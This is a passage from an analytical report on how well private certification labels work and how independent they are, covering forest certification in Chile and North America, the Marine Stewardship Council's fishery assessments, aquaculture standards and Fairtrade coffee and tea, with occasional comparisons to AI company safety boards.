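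Competition seems to have raised the industry label's standards, mostly where the cost was low, and it did not produce a race to the bottom between these two labels. But the comparison covers only written rules, not how strictly auditors applied them. Also, not every industry-backed label seems to have kept improving. PEFC's chief executive, Michael Berger, told its 2024 assembly that PEFC had not changed much overall in 25 years, and the minutes give "outdated standards" as one example.

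### Separating a label's effect from its owners' habits

Certified forests may be in better condition than others even if certification has changed nothing. An owner who already meets the standard is more likely to apply, because the label costs them little more than an audit, while an owner who clears forest every year would have to give up income. Researchers call this selection, and it makes a simple comparison of certified and uncertified forests misleading.

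Suppose that certified owners cleared 1.0% of their natural forest a year before they joined a scheme and 0.8% afterwards, while uncertified owners went from 3.0% to 2.8%. (The figures are only an illustration.) Looking only at the later years, certified owners clear two percentage points less, which looks like a large success. But clearing fell by 0.2 points in both groups, so the scheme's estimated effect is

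(0.8 − 1.0) − (2.8 − 3.0) = 0.

This calculation, known as difference-in-differences, removes any difference between owners that stays the same over time. It still gives a wrong estimate if the two groups would have changed differently without the scheme. For instance, owners of flat land near a port may respond more to a rise in timber prices than owners of remote hillsides. Researchers therefore often match the groups first, comparing each certified property with uncertified ones that looked about equally likely to join.

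### Three schemes in Chile

Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, combined both methods. By the end of the twentieth century, the main cause of deforestation in Chile was the replacement of natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. Three private schemes set out to end it:

- FSC, whose Chilean standards came out of negotiations between companies, environmental groups and others. Nearly all the companies it certified in its first five years there had taken part in writing the rules.
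- CERTFOR, a national label that the main forestry trade association developed with several quasi-governmental agencies. Environmental groups had no part in setting the standard. PEFC later endorsed it.
- The Joint Solutions Project, an agreement of 2003 in which the two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC, promised not to clear natural forest on their land. It followed a hostile campaign in which the group ForestEthics bought advertisements in the *New York Times*, after which the retailer Home Depot helped bring the companies and ten environmental groups together. A third company, MASISA, reached a similar agreement in 2007.

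All three prohibited further conversion of natural forest to plantations and called for third-party monitoring. FSC also restricted the certification of plantations that had replaced natural forest since 1994. The Joint Solutions Project also barred companies from encouraging other landowners to clear forest.

The study covered properties owned by forestry companies, which held 329,000 hectares of natural forest in 1986. By 2011 the owners had converted 38% of it to plantations. Heilmayr and Lambin calculated the yearly rate of conversion on each property for 1986–2001 and 2001–2011, matched properties with similar physical, geographic and economic characteristics, and compared how their rates had changed. The table shows the estimated effect of each scheme on properties that belonged only to that scheme. For comparison, the average conversion rate across all the properties was 2.11% a year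 in 2001–2011.

| Scheme | Change in yearly conversion rate, in percentage points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| FSC only | −0.870 | ±0.373 |
| Joint Solutions Project only | −0.508 | ±0.304 |
| CERTFOR only | No significant reduction | |
| Any of the three, alone or combined | −0.338 | ±0.294 |

The last row is equivalent to a 2% to 23% reduction in the rate of conversion. It is the least robust of the estimates. One company may make the decisions for hundreds of properties, so those properties are not really independent evidence. When Heilmayr and Lambin allowed for this, the overall effect was no longer significant (p = 0.17), although it was significant in a further model that accounted for company characteristics. The separate effects of FSC and the Joint Solutions Project remained significant in all three versions of the main analysis.

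In direct comparisons, FSC reduced conversion more than either of the other schemes, and the Joint Solutions Project reduced it more than CERTFOR. FSC's advantage over the Joint Solutions Project was less certain because it weakened when the model allowed for neighbouring properties influencing one another. The study made 24 comparisons, so about one would be expected to look significant by chance even if no scheme had worked.

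Properties in several schemes did no better than the schemes' separate effects would suggest, and sometimes did worse than properties in only one. Heilmayr and Lambin also checked whether owners had moved their clearing to nearby properties outside the schemes. They found no sign of this, though the check would miss clearing that shifted to distant land through the timber market.

The two schemes that had an effect drew in different kinds of properties. Before they joined, FSC's properties had lower rates of clearing than other plantation properties, probably in part because the 1994 rule made certification harder for companies that had cleared a lot. The Joint Solutions Project drew in properties with high rates because campaigners had targeted the companies they most wanted to change. In Chile, an FSC certificate was therefore a sign of a relatively careful owner as well as a cause of less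 clearing. Membership of the Joint Solutions Project suggested a bad record, even though the agreement constrained the companies that signed it. Similarly, finding out whether careful companies are the ones that create safety boards would not settle whether those boards constrain them.

Matching and difference-in-differences can't remove every form of selection. A company whose new managers had already decided to stop clearing might have joined FSC for that reason, and Heilmayr and Lambin would then have attributed the change to FSC. They had data from only one period before the schemes began, so they couldn't check whether the groups had been moving in parallel.

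### Did collaboration make the difference?

Heilmayr and Lambin concluded that more collaborative schemes achieved better results than more confrontational ones. They ranked FSC as the most collaborative, described the Joint Solutions Project as mixing confrontation and collaboration, and placed CERTFOR last because it arguably had the least engagement between companies and civil society. The size of the effects follows the same order, but three schemes could fall in that order for many reasons, and Heilmayr and Lambin wrote that they were "unable to claim a causal link" between collaboration and environmental performance.

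The word "confrontational" also fits the evidence poorly, because the scheme that began with a public attack on the companies did better than the one industry designed without such an attack. The campaign's influence extended beyond the agreement. Arauco and CMPC at first supported CERTFOR as an alternative to FSC, but both later sought FSC certification after environmental groups kept criticising CERTFOR. Environmental groups helped settle the terms of both of the more effective schemes, whether or not the companies had invited them.

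CERTFOR's standard moved towards FSC's, as SFI's did. Early outside assessments found that CERTFOR protected natural forest weakly, but its final standard for plantations clearly limited conversion. Heilmayr and Lambin thought FSC's presence might explain the change. Unlike in the American comparison, researchers also measured what happened in Chile's forests, and they found no clear benefit from CERTFOR alone.

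Results from other countries are mixed. Heilmayr and Lambin cite two earlier studies that also combined matching with data over time. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) found that forest certification had reduced deforestation in Indonesia, while Blackman, Goff and Planter (2015) found no significant effect in Mexico. The Mexican result may mean that certification changed nothing, or that its effect was too small to detect. Either way, a certificate that works in one country may do little in another, where the owners who join may already have been clearing little forest.

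### The complaints about SFI and PEFC

In November 2022, according to Greenpeace, the environmental law organisation Ecojustice complained about SFI to Canada's Competition Bureau, which enforces the law against misleading claims. Global News reported that Ecojustice acted for eight environmental groups and that the Bureau opened an inquiry. The groups want SFI to stop calling its certification "sustainable", correct its claims publicly and pay a $10 million fine. Corporate Knights' *Canada’s biggest sustainable forest label has a clear-cutting problem* sets out each side's arguments.

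They mainly argue that SFI's standard requires companies to have programmes but not to achieve any particular result. Peter Wood, a forestry professor at the University of British Columbia who signed the complaint, says a company must have a programme that "addresses" the protection of endangered species, for example, but the standard doesn't require the programme to work. The groups also said they had never seen a company denied SFI certification, or stripped of it, for failing to meet the requirements.

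SFI replied that the complaint "has no merit". It pointed to its balanced board and its regular public revisions of the standard, and argued that disagreement among experts doesn't make a method misleading. SFI also says that its 114 indicators include fixed requirements on matters such as reforestation, harvesting and chemicals, and that even the flexible indicators require specific results. It told Corporate Knights that companies had relinquished 19 certificates between January 2022 and June 2024 because they could not meet new requirements.

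The 19 certificates are a better answer than the general defence, since a standard that every company could meet would not have driven any out. But they don't fully answer the complaint, because these companies gave up their certificates when the rules changed, rather than losing them after a certifier found a violation. It would also help to know how many certificates SFI had in total.

When Corporate Knights reported on the case in April 2026, the Bureau had taken no enforcement action, and Ecojustice had heard nothing since a single meeting soon after the inquiry began. The Bureau said the law required it to keep its work confidential, so its silence supports neither side. The case is also mostly about the wording of a standard, and none of the deforestation studies described above measured SFI's effect. The most similar scheme they cover is CERTFOR, which also has industry origins and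 PEFC's endorsement, but Chilean plantations are a poor guide to logging in British Columbia.

Friends of the Earth and the Malaysian think tank RimbaWatch reported deforestation and violations of Indigenous rights linked to timber certified under a Malaysian scheme that PEFC endorses. The organisation that runs the scheme disputed the report. Friends of the Earth then complained to Britain's Advertising Standards Authority about PEFC's claims to British consumers. Speare-Cole (2026) reported in *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* that PEFC UK agreed to remove the claims and the regulator closed the case without a formal ruling. PEFC UK said the changes did not mean it accepted the allegations.

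The website's earlier wording was that certification "proves" that products come from sustainably managed forests, recycled material and other controlled sources, and that they are therefore good for people and the environment. The new wording is much more modest: the material comes from certified forests or from suppliers "assessed against applicable PEFC standards". An audit can support the new claim fairly easily. The earlier claim, which buyers care about most, depends on whether the standards are demanding enough and whether meeting them makes a difference to the forest.

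### Criticism of FSC

FSC's critics focus much of their criticism on the balanced vote that is supposed to protect it. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting in Bali* describes commentators from industry and civil society who consider the system corrupt, and accuses the wood industry of organising to veto the most important changes. Earthsight, which investigates environmental crime, objected most strongly to FSC's decision at its October 2022 assembly to reverse its long-standing policy on pulp and paper companies that convert forest to plantations.

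FSC presents the equal chambers as the main safeguard against control by any one interest, and says its system is widely regarded as the most credible and effective. The voting rules lend some support to both views, since they stop industry from passing a motion alone. But a near-veto protects whatever rules already exist, so it helps environmental groups when the rules are strict and companies when critics want to tighten them. The near-veto can't explain the 2022 reversal, because a motion to change policy needs substantial support from outside the economic chamber. Either many environmental and social members agreed with the change, or they accepted it as part of a bargain.

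### Strict rules and results on the ground

The stricter label usually covers less forest. In 2011, the Congressional Research Service put FSC's certified area in the United States at 33 million acres and SFI's at 58 million. If FSC's rules achieve more per acre, they might still achieve less in total, the trade-off in the models of competing labels described earlier. We can't tell which label achieved more in the United States without an estimate of what each changed on the land.

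Even owners who accepted a strict rule did not fully deliver what it promised. All three Chilean schemes were meant to end the conversion of natural forest, but together they reduced it by 2–23%. Part of the shortfall comes from how the study measured the change, since its second period began in 2001, before the schemes had taken effect. Still, Heilmayr and Lambin estimated that the schemes saved 3,820 hectares in total, while owners converted 124,000 hectares over the study's 25 years.

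The ban was almost the same in each scheme, so its wording can't explain why FSC's effect differed from CERTFOR's. FSC's rule on past clearing may have helped, because a company that broke the ban risked losing the chance to certify the new plantation later. Environmental groups that had negotiated the terms may also have watched more closely for violations. Or the companies that chose FSC may have been readier to change. An outsider trying to predict which ban companies would follow would probably have learned more from who had agreed to it and what a company would lose by breaking it than from its text. However, three schemes in one country are weak evidence for a general rule.

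## Can a label that a company helped to found become independent?

A label can become independent of a company that helped found it. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) began in 1997 as a joint project of the consumer goods company Unilever and the conservation group WWF. Its blue label marks wild-caught fish from fisheries that meet its standard. MSC separated from both founders in 1999, and WWF has since objected to at least four certifications without stopping any. MSC has found it harder to become independent of the fishing industry as a whole, because it earns more when companies sell more labelled fish.

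### Why Unilever and WWF founded it

Unilever was one of the world's largest buyers of fish and had reason to worry about its supply. The cod fishery off Newfoundland had collapsed in 1992 after decades of overfishing, and Trellis' *Unilever Sustainable Fishing Certification System* mentions the well-documented depletion of North Sea cod. Unilever wanted to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005, according to *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013). WWF wanted to use market pressure to change fishing. In an interview that MSC (2018) published, WWF recalled deciding, soon after the Forest Stewardship Council's launch, that seafood buyers offered one of the most effective ways to do this.

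MSC was set up to check the fisheries that supplied Unilever, not Unilever itself. Strict rules would mostly burden the suppliers, while Unilever would gain from healthier stocks, as long as enough fisheries passed to keep its factories busy. An AI company that creates a safety board is asking for checks on its own decisions, so it has more to lose if the board is strict. MSC is therefore an easier case for independence than most AI safety boards.

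The separation was not complete in 1999. The Ecologist's *Behind the eco labels* reported in 2007 that neither founder still sat on MSC's board and that most of MSC's money came from charitable foundations and government agencies, but that Unilever was still contributing. Unilever had less at stake by then, because it had sold its frozen food brand Iglo in 2006. Also in 2006, according to MSC's *Our history*, MSC handed the accreditation of certifiers to a separate organisation, Assurance Services International (ASI).

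### How a fishery earns the label

MSC describes an assessment that takes many months:

1. The fishery hires and pays a certifier, whose experts collect evidence from scientists, fishery managers and conservation groups.
2. The experts score the fishery out of 100 on 28 performance indicators. These come under three principles: healthy stocks, limited harm to the environment, and effective management.
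3. Independent experts review the assessment, and the certifier publishes a final draft with its decision.
4. Anyone who took part in the assessment has 15 working days to object.
5. If the fishery passes, it holds the certificate for five years, with an audit every year.

To pass, a fishery needs at least 60 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 under each principle. Wherever it scores below 80, it must accept a condition, which is a requirement to reach 80 within five years. Suppose, for simplicity, that a principle had five equally weighted indicators and a fishery scored

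(100 + 95 + 85 + 60 + 60) / 5 = 80.

The fishery would pass with two conditions. Strength in one area can therefore make up for weakness in another, as long as no score is below 60, and the certificate is based partly on improvements that the fishery has promised but not yet made.

Shoppers can't see any of this on the packet. Christian and colleagues give the example of two Canadian swordfish fisheries that earned the same label, one using harpoons and the other using long lines of baited hooks. The harpoon fishery caught nothing else by accident and got a perfect score on the environmental principle. The longline fishery barely passed that principle, with six conditions. Its boats caught about 20,000 swordfish a year, along with roughly 100,000 sharks, 1,200 loggerhead turtles and 170 leatherback turtles, some of which survived.

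MSC deliberately admits fisheries at a score of 60 because it regards their progress from 60 to 80 as a benefit in itself. A study that MSC commissioned in 2011 from MRAG, one of its certifiers, found little evidence of such progress. Christian and colleagues report that 9% of fisheries that began at 80 or above on stock health later fell below it, and only 9% rose from below 80 to at least 80. MRAG attributed the falls to changes in the scoring method. It also found that fisheries had the most potential to change before certification, while preparing to meet the minimum. If so, a study that starts on the day of certification would miss much of the label's effect.

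### What objections achieve

Until 2025, objections went to an independent adjudicator, usually a lawyer. If the objector and the certifier could not agree, the adjudicator held a hearing and could dismiss the objection, uphold it or send the assessment back to the certifier. The adjudicator did not rescore the fishery. An objector had to show something like a serious procedural flaw, a mistake about an important fact, or a score that "no reasonable certification body could have reached".

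Christian and colleagues found 19 formal objections in MSC's first 15 years, only one of which ended with a fishery being refused the label. Marine Scotland, a government body, filed that objection over mackerel catch limits that the Faroe Islands had set on their own, so no conservation group had stopped a certification. Three others ended early because one objector withdrew over the cost, one reached an agreement with the fishery, and one did not pay the fee. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (Jacquet, Pauly and colleagues, 2010) put the maximum fee at £15,000 until August 2010, when MSC cut it to £5,000.

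Christian and colleagues concluded that MSC's principles were too lenient and that certifiers and adjudicators interpreted them generously. Several of them worked for groups, including Greenpeace and Oceana, that had filed some of the objections, so they were partly judging their own cases. One success in 19 objections could mean the rules were lax, but it could also mean most assessments were sound or the grounds for objecting were narrow.

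The Pacific hake case shows how narrow the review of an objection could be. While the certifier was assessing the fishery, scientists published a new estimate that put the stock at greater risk. The adjudicator ruled that the certifier could disregard the estimate because it had appeared during the assessment, and added that the fishery would have met the standard anyway. This second finding supports the criticism of MSC's principles better than the number of objections does, because it means that a stock at significant risk of overfishing could pass.

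The 17 certified fisheries that had faced objections made up 12% of MSC's fisheries but 35% of its certified tonnage. More than half of that 35% came from a single fishery, for pollock in the Bering Sea and around the Aleutian Islands. The figure is therefore weak evidence about large fisheries in general, though critics often cite it to argue that MSC favours industrial fishing.

In MSC's own later count of 46 assessments that drew objections, two fisheries were refused certification as a result, about the same rate as Christian and colleagues found. MSC also reports that four in five objections changed the assessment. In Chile, for example, a hake fishery accepted measures to keep albatrosses away from its gear. Objections therefore rarely stop a certification, but they often change its terms. MSC's four-in-five figure doesn't distinguish a costly new condition from a small correction to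 a score.

Certifiers refuse many more fisheries than objectors stop. *Small is beautiful, but large is certified* (Le Manach et al., 2020) reports that at the end of 2017, 210 fisheries had certificates, 44 had failed their first assessment, and another 76 had lost their certificates or withdrawn. Outsiders can count these outcomes because certifiers publish their decisions, but they could not count disagreements between an AI company and a safety board that meets in private.

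### Are certified stocks healthier?

Certified stocks are healthier on average than uncertified ones. *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2012) compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones and found that 74% of the certified stocks and 44% of the others were above the size that would support the largest sustainable catch. Gutiérrez was working for MSC by 2013.

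Froese and Proelss, by contrast, reported in 2012 that 31% of certified stocks were overfished. Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2013), in *Rebuttal to Froese and Proelss “Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood”*, replied that this figure relied on an unusual definition of "overfished" and unrealistic estimates of how large the stocks should be. Froese and Proelss counted a stock as overfished if it was below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, while the more usual threshold is about half that size. MSC calls stocks between the two levels "depleted", and by its own assessment 27% of 45 certified stocks were in that range. By either side's figures, roughly a quarter to a third of certified stocks were smaller than they should have been, and much of the disagreement was over whether to call them overfished.

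The two sides differed more on how many stocks were still subject to overfishing. Froese and Proelss put the share at 30% of certified stocks with data, and MSC put it at 16%. Even the lower figure may surprise shoppers who take the label to mean that overfishing has stopped.

None of these figures shows that certification made stocks healthier. Gutiérrez and colleagues also looked at fisheries that chose not to continue after a confidential preliminary assessment. These were catching fish at 92% of the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch, compared with 67% for certified fisheries. This suggests that the label attracts fisheries that were already more careful, as FSC's label did in Chile. Certified stocks also grew by 46% over ten years while uncertified stocks grew by 9%, but many of the certified fisheries probably joined late in that decade, so some of the growth came before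 certification.

### When a founder objects

In 2009 the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC) objected to the certification of a fishery for Antarctic krill, the small crustaceans that many whales, penguins and seals eat, but its objection failed. In February 2026 a certifier recommended renewing the certificate for three companies. One of them, the Norwegian firm QRILL, took 52% of the 2025 catch, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic krill fishery receives sustainability certification despite concerns* (2026). ASOC objected again, and this time so did WWF's British branch.

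WWF (2026) argued that concentrated fishing was causing local shortages of krill. Aker BioMarine, which sells ingredients made from the krill, replied that the catch limit is only about 1% of the krill in the area and that observers join every trip (release reproduced in Ohlemeier, 2026, *Antarctic Krill Fishery Behind Aker BioMarine's Krill Ingredients Recertified by the MSC*). Both claims can be true, because a fleet that takes 1% of a region's krill may take a much larger share of the krill near a particular penguin colony. The fishery reached its limit and closed early in 2025 and 2026.

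The objections went through a process that MSC began piloting in February 2025. According to MSC, the adjudicator now decides only whether an objection is admissible, unless ASI refers the case for a hearing. ASI investigates whether the certifier followed the rules and publishes its findings. ASI knows far more about fishery assessments than most lawyers do, but it also supervises the certifiers, so finding serious mistakes by one of them could also reflect badly on ASI.

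ASI concluded on 6 November 2026 that the certification could go ahead, and the three companies received five-year certificates on 12 November. El Tambor's *La pesquería de kril antártico vuelve a obtener el sello de sostenibilidad* reports that ASOC's objection led to two new conditions. ASOC still thinks the fishery should have lost its certificate.

WWF had to object through the same process as everyone else, and it lost, which is good evidence that it no longer controls MSC. The evidence about Unilever is weaker, because there has been no comparable public dispute between Unilever and MSC. Independence from both founders also had a drawback, since WWF was the founder more likely to demand strict rules. The Maritime Executive's *WWF: Sustainable-Seafood Label MSC Needs Reform* (2018) reported that WWF was calling for changes to the label it helped create.

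### What replaced the founders' money

MSC could do without Unilever because it had other sources of money. In 2011 it had about 40 donors, including the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Companies that put the MSC logo on their products also pay a fee based on the volume of seafood. Christian and colleagues found that these fees rose from 7% of MSC's budget in 2006 to 49.4%, or $10.2 million, in 2011.

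Charging many companies removed Unilever's leverage over MSC, because no single company can threaten MSC by withholding its fee in the way that a founder could by withholding a large grant. But the companies that pay all still benefit from having plenty of certified fish to sell, and so does MSC. A safety board that serves one AI company would find it difficult even to spread its funding across many payers, because it has no similar group of customers to charge.

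A standard strict enough to exclude the largest of the 17 fisheries that had faced objections could have been expensive for MSC. If fees had been proportional to certified tonnage, those 17 would have brought in 35% of the fees, or about 17% of MSC's budget. The true share could be quite different, since companies pay only for products that carry the logo, and 85% of the Gulf of California sardine catch, for example, becomes fishmeal.

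The pressure to grow also came from retailers. In 2006 Walmart promised to buy all its wild-caught fish from certified fisheries by 2011. According to Christian and colleagues, this pushed MSC to certify large fisheries faster. MSC's *A Decade of Change* (2026) reports that by March 2026, 20% of the world's wild catch by volume came from fisheries in MSC's programme. Growth serves MSC's mission as well as its income, because the label can't improve fisheries that don't take part, so it is hard to tell from growth alone whether mission or income is driving MSC's decisions.

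MSC doesn't decide which fisheries pass, so any influence from its income would most likely be on the standard that certifiers apply. Outsiders can look for that influence by comparing the latest version of the standard with earlier ones.

### A stricter standard, postponed

MSC spent four years preparing version 3 of its Fisheries Standard, then in January 2024 gave fisheries two more years to adopt it. In SeaChoice's *New MSC standard delayed*, Make Stewardship Count, a coalition of more than 90 conservation organisations, experts and academics, protested the delay, saying the new version would have set a higher standard. That June, MSC's chief executive, Rupert Howes, called version 3 "problematic and challenging to apply" (MSC, 2024). MSC was concerned that many fisheries, and the agencies that manage them, might not have the data that the new evidence rules required.

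The latest published version is 3.1, which made technical corrections in 2024. MSC still lets many fisheries use version 2.01. A public consultation on further changes runs until 8 December 2026. MSC's *Fisheries Program Revisions* gives September 2027 as the expected date for version 4, which would take effect in early 2028. Certified fisheries must use it at their next reassessment only if their current certificate expires after 1 March 2030.

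One plausible explanation for the delay is that MSC was fixing a mistake, since certifiers can't apply a standard consistently if the evidence it requires doesn't exist. Another is that MSC was protecting its income, which would have fallen if many fisheries couldn't meet the standard and less fish carried the label. The content of version 4 should help to distinguish these explanations. If the problem was only the evidence rules, MSC can make them workable without lowering the level of performance it expects of fisheries.

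The proposals so far could make MSC's standards stricter in some areas and looser in others. Strong (2026), in *MSC seeks feedback on fisheries standards*, reports that MSC wants more rigorous assessments of how fisheries harm endangered, threatened and protected species. It also wants to align its rules on independent observers and cameras with common international practice, which could make them stricter or looser. MSC developed the proposals with fishery assessors, fishing representatives and environmental groups.

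### Who controls the rules for farmed fish

Two labels for farmed fish differ in how close their standards are to industry. The Global Seafood Alliance, a trade association, runs Best Aquaculture Practices and issues its standards. The Aquaculture Stewardship Council (ASC), a separate non-profit, writes its standards with producers, environmental groups, academics, regulators and others. In reply to a US Senate inquiry, ASC said this keeps the standards from being "driven by any single interest group" (Perishable News, *ASC Responds to U.S. Senate Inquiry*, 2026). That is ASC's description of itself, and people who help draft a standard don't necessarily have a vote on the final text.

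The trade association's label has still become stricter, as the Sustainable Forestry Initiative did while industry ran it. Global Seafood Alliance's *GSA Releases Salmon Farm Standard Issue 3.0* lists stronger requirements on human rights, predator protection and humane slaughter, along with two-day audits for every salmon farm. These changes, which took effect in August 2026, don't show that the label is as strict as ASC's or that either label has improved conditions at farms.

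Who controls the standard probably matters most when a proposed rule would cost producers more than the label earns them. Outsiders may have written much of Best Aquaculture Practices, but the trade association issues it, and its members could in principle press it to drop such a rule. Producers who dislike a rule proposed for the Aquaculture Stewardship Council (ASC) standard have to persuade people outside the industry as well.

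## What changed when companies replaced fair trade labels with their own schemes?

Farmers mainly lost control over money and rules. In 2017 the British supermarket Sainsbury's replaced the Fairtrade label on its best-selling own-brand teas with its own scheme, Fairly Traded. The new scheme kept a guaranteed minimum price and an extra payment for community projects. But Sainsbury's own foundation took charge of that payment, which farmers' organisations had previously managed.

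This doesn't show that the farmers became poorer. Fairtrade has raised coffee growers' incomes only slightly in Costa Rica and Guatemala, and a coffee buyer's own programme in Colombia seems to have benefited growers.

### What Fairtrade requires of a buyer

A company that buys coffee as Fairtrade must pay a fixed minimum price, or the market price if that is higher. It also pays a premium, which the farmers' cooperative spends on projects that its members choose democratically. According to de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, the minimum in Central America was 121 cents a pound until June 2008, and the premium was 5 cents until June 2007. During the coffee crisis of 2001–2003, when the market price was about 61 cents, the buyer therefore owed

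121 + 5 = 126 cents,

or roughly twice the market price. At a market price of 150 cents, the buyer would have owed 155, so the label would have added little.

An organisation called FLOCERT handles audits and certification, according to Fairtrade's *Annual Report 2023*, so buyers don't audit themselves. The checks seem to work, since de Janvry and colleagues found that Fairtrade prices closely followed the rules. But the rules don't require a company to buy any particular amount or to keep buying.

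Fairtrade International, which sets the standards, has two groups of members. Producer networks represent farmers and workers in Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. National and regional organisations promote and license the label where shoppers buy the goods. Fairtrade International's *Constitution of the Association* (2026) gives each group 50% of the votes in the General Assembly, however many delegates the group sends. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and changes to the constitution need 75%. Producers' delegates voting together can therefore block any decision, but they can't pass one alone.

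Supermarkets and coffee companies have no vote, whereas timber companies share a third of the vote at the Forest Stewardship Council. Producers have somewhat less weight on Fairtrade International's board, where each group nominates the same number of members and at least three others are independent. Individual farmers are also several steps away from a vote, because the networks send the delegates, who don't have to follow instructions.

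Producers had less power before June 2013, holding only three of the 22 votes, according to Global Coffee Report (2013). Their present share is also unusual. The think tank IISD reviewed organisations that set sustainability standards and found that producers with seats often have votes but rarely a veto (IISD, 2023).

### Who gained from Fairtrade coffee in Costa Rica

Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022), in *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, followed every coffee mill in Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014. They compared each mill with itself over time and used the fact that certification is worth more when the market price falls below the Fairtrade minimum. If certified mills were merely better run, their advantage would have little reason to change with the gap between the two prices.

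Certified mills' price advantage grew by an average of only 0.11 cents for every extra cent between the Fairtrade price and the ordinary one. This implies that they sold about 11% of their eligible coffee as Fairtrade and the rest at ordinary prices.

Dragusanu and colleagues then used household surveys from 2001 to 2009 to see who received the money. The table shows the estimated effect of a district going from no Fairtrade exports to the average level.

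| Group | Share of people working in coffee | Change in average income |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled growers, mostly farm owners | 33% | +2.2% |
| Pickers and other unskilled workers | 61% | No significant change |
| Intermediaries and their employees | 6% | −2.6% |

About a tenth of the farm owners' gain came out of intermediaries' income. Intermediaries earned about 40% more than farm owners, so this transfer reduced inequality. But pickers, the poorest and largest group, gained nothing measurable, because the higher price goes to those who sell the coffee. Fairtrade's rules entitle pickers to at least the minimum or average wage in their region, as Dragusanu and colleagues note, but that may be no more than they would earn anyway.

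Cooperatives in Costa Rica commonly spend the premium on schools and scholarships, but the study found no increase in school enrolment. Among intermediaries' children, high school enrolment fell by 7.3 percentage points. Control over the premium therefore does not guarantee that it achieves its purpose, although enrolment is a crude measure that would not reflect better buildings or teaching.

The estimates cover only short-run effects, so they leave out any benefit from steadier relationships with buyers. Selection may also work differently here than it did for forests and fish. Several cooperatives told the researchers they had turned to Fairtrade because they had trouble selling their coffee otherwise. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified producers could therefore make the label look worse than it is.

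### How free entry erodes the gain

De Janvry and colleagues explain why farmers sell so little of their certified coffee as Fairtrade. Any cooperative that meets the standards can join, and nobody limits the total amount of certified coffee to what shoppers will buy. Since 2004 producers have also paid for their own certification. They pay it on all their coffee but earn the extra price only on the part that sells as Fairtrade, so joining stops being worthwhile when

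share sold as Fairtrade × extra price = cost of certification.

Suppose the market price is above the minimum, so Fairtrade adds only a premium of 10 cents a pound, and certification costs 3 cents a pound. A cooperative gains from joining if it can sell more than 30% of its coffee as Fairtrade. Others keep joining until the share falls to about 30% and the gain disappears. If shoppers bought no more than before, doubling the premium to 20 cents would help only until the share fell to 15%.

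De Janvry and colleagues tested this with records from a Guatemalan association of about 100 cooperatives, covering 1997 to 2009. Some deliveries went partly to Fairtrade buyers and partly to ordinary ones, so the researchers could compare prices for the same coffee. The association had certified all its coffee but sold only 13% to 28% of it as Fairtrade, depending on the year. In 2001–2003, when the Fairtrade price was about 60 cents above the market price, the average gain across all certified coffee was only 10.4 cents.

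After certification costs, the gain over the whole period averaged 2.5 cents a pound. If the cooperative passed on all of it, the median coffee-growing household in a cooperative would get about $53 a year, or 1.5% of its spending. If the household received the same share that it gets of ordinary coffee sales, it would get about $20 a year. From 2005 to 2009, when market prices were high, the association lost 1.2 cents a pound by taking part.

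The label gave too little protection in bad years to make up for the loss in good ones, because so much coffee sold without it. The standard deviation of the association's prices, which measures how much they varied, was 32.0 cents, compared with an estimated 32.4 cents without Fairtrade. It would have been 14.3 cents if all the coffee had sold at the Fairtrade price.

These results come from one association, though its average Fairtrade share of 22% is close to the 26% average of the available global estimates. A wider review, summarised in a case study for Britain's Research Excellence Framework, also found small gains in certified farmers' prices and incomes. But it found no effect on total household income, and wages were slightly lower.

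Neither coffee study can show whether producers' votes matter, because nearly all the data come from before 2013, the year producers gained half the votes. Producers also can't use their votes to make shoppers buy more coffee. They could use them to restrict entry, which would raise the gain for existing members but shut out other poor farmers.

### How Sainsbury's took over the premium

Sainsbury's was the world's largest Fairtrade retailer when it announced its own scheme, Fairly Traded, in May 2017. It invited the Fairtrade Foundation, which runs the Fairtrade label in Britain, to join the trial. The foundation refused, saying the change would affect 229,000 farmers. The table compares the two schemes, using Sainsbury's description of Fairly Traded in its evidence to the Advertising Standards Authority.

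| | Fairtrade | Fairly Traded |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum price | Yes | Yes |
| Who holds the premium | Farmers' organisations | The Sainsbury's Foundation, in a separate fund for each organisation |
| Who decides how to spend it | Farmers' organisations | Producers draft plans and share them with the foundation's advisory board |
| Who controls the rules | Fairtrade International, where producers hold half the votes | Sainsbury's, with advice from outside experts |
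| Who checks | FLOCERT | Auditors working with Sainsbury's, including PwC |

Most of the dispute was about the premium. After meeting the company in Nairobi, tea producers in Fairtrade's African network wrote in an open letter, "We work for, own our product and own our premium," according to The Grocer, a trade magazine. They compared the new arrangement to colonial rule. The Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *Farmers are clear* reproduces a passage in which they said they already accounted for their projects to their own general assemblies. Under the new scheme, they would also have to explain their plans to a board in London.

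Co-op News reported that farmers would get the money only if they applied successfully for grants. Sainsbury's rejected this, saying that each organisation's share depended on how much tea it had sold to Sainsbury's, and that the money would remain available for two years if Sainsbury's stopped buying. This protects an organisation from losing its share to another one, but it doesn't settle who makes the final decision on a project. If the foundation could refuse to release the money for a plan it disliked, the farmers had lost control of money that was still nominally theirs.

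Sainsbury's told Reuters Events that managing the premium itself would bring "a much more strategic level of benefit to the farmers", for example in preparing for climate change. It also wanted to give smaller groups within producer organisations more say, and hoped to attract money from other funders. It promised to keep the premium at an equivalent level. Some producers supported the scheme. According to The Independent, Sainsbury's released a statement in which the manager of a Malawian tea farmers' association welcomed it "wholeheartedly". This statement and a letter that Fairtrade published are both weak evidence of what most farmers thought, because each organisation chose which views to publicise.

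Sainsbury's said that its senior leaders had set up and ran the advisory board, although the board looked fairly independent on paper. It had an independent chair and up to nine members, only three of them Sainsbury's employees. Sainsbury's described the outsiders as coming from charities, universities and other non-governmental organisations. Farmers can't vote such experts out, even if the experts understand farmers' problems very well.

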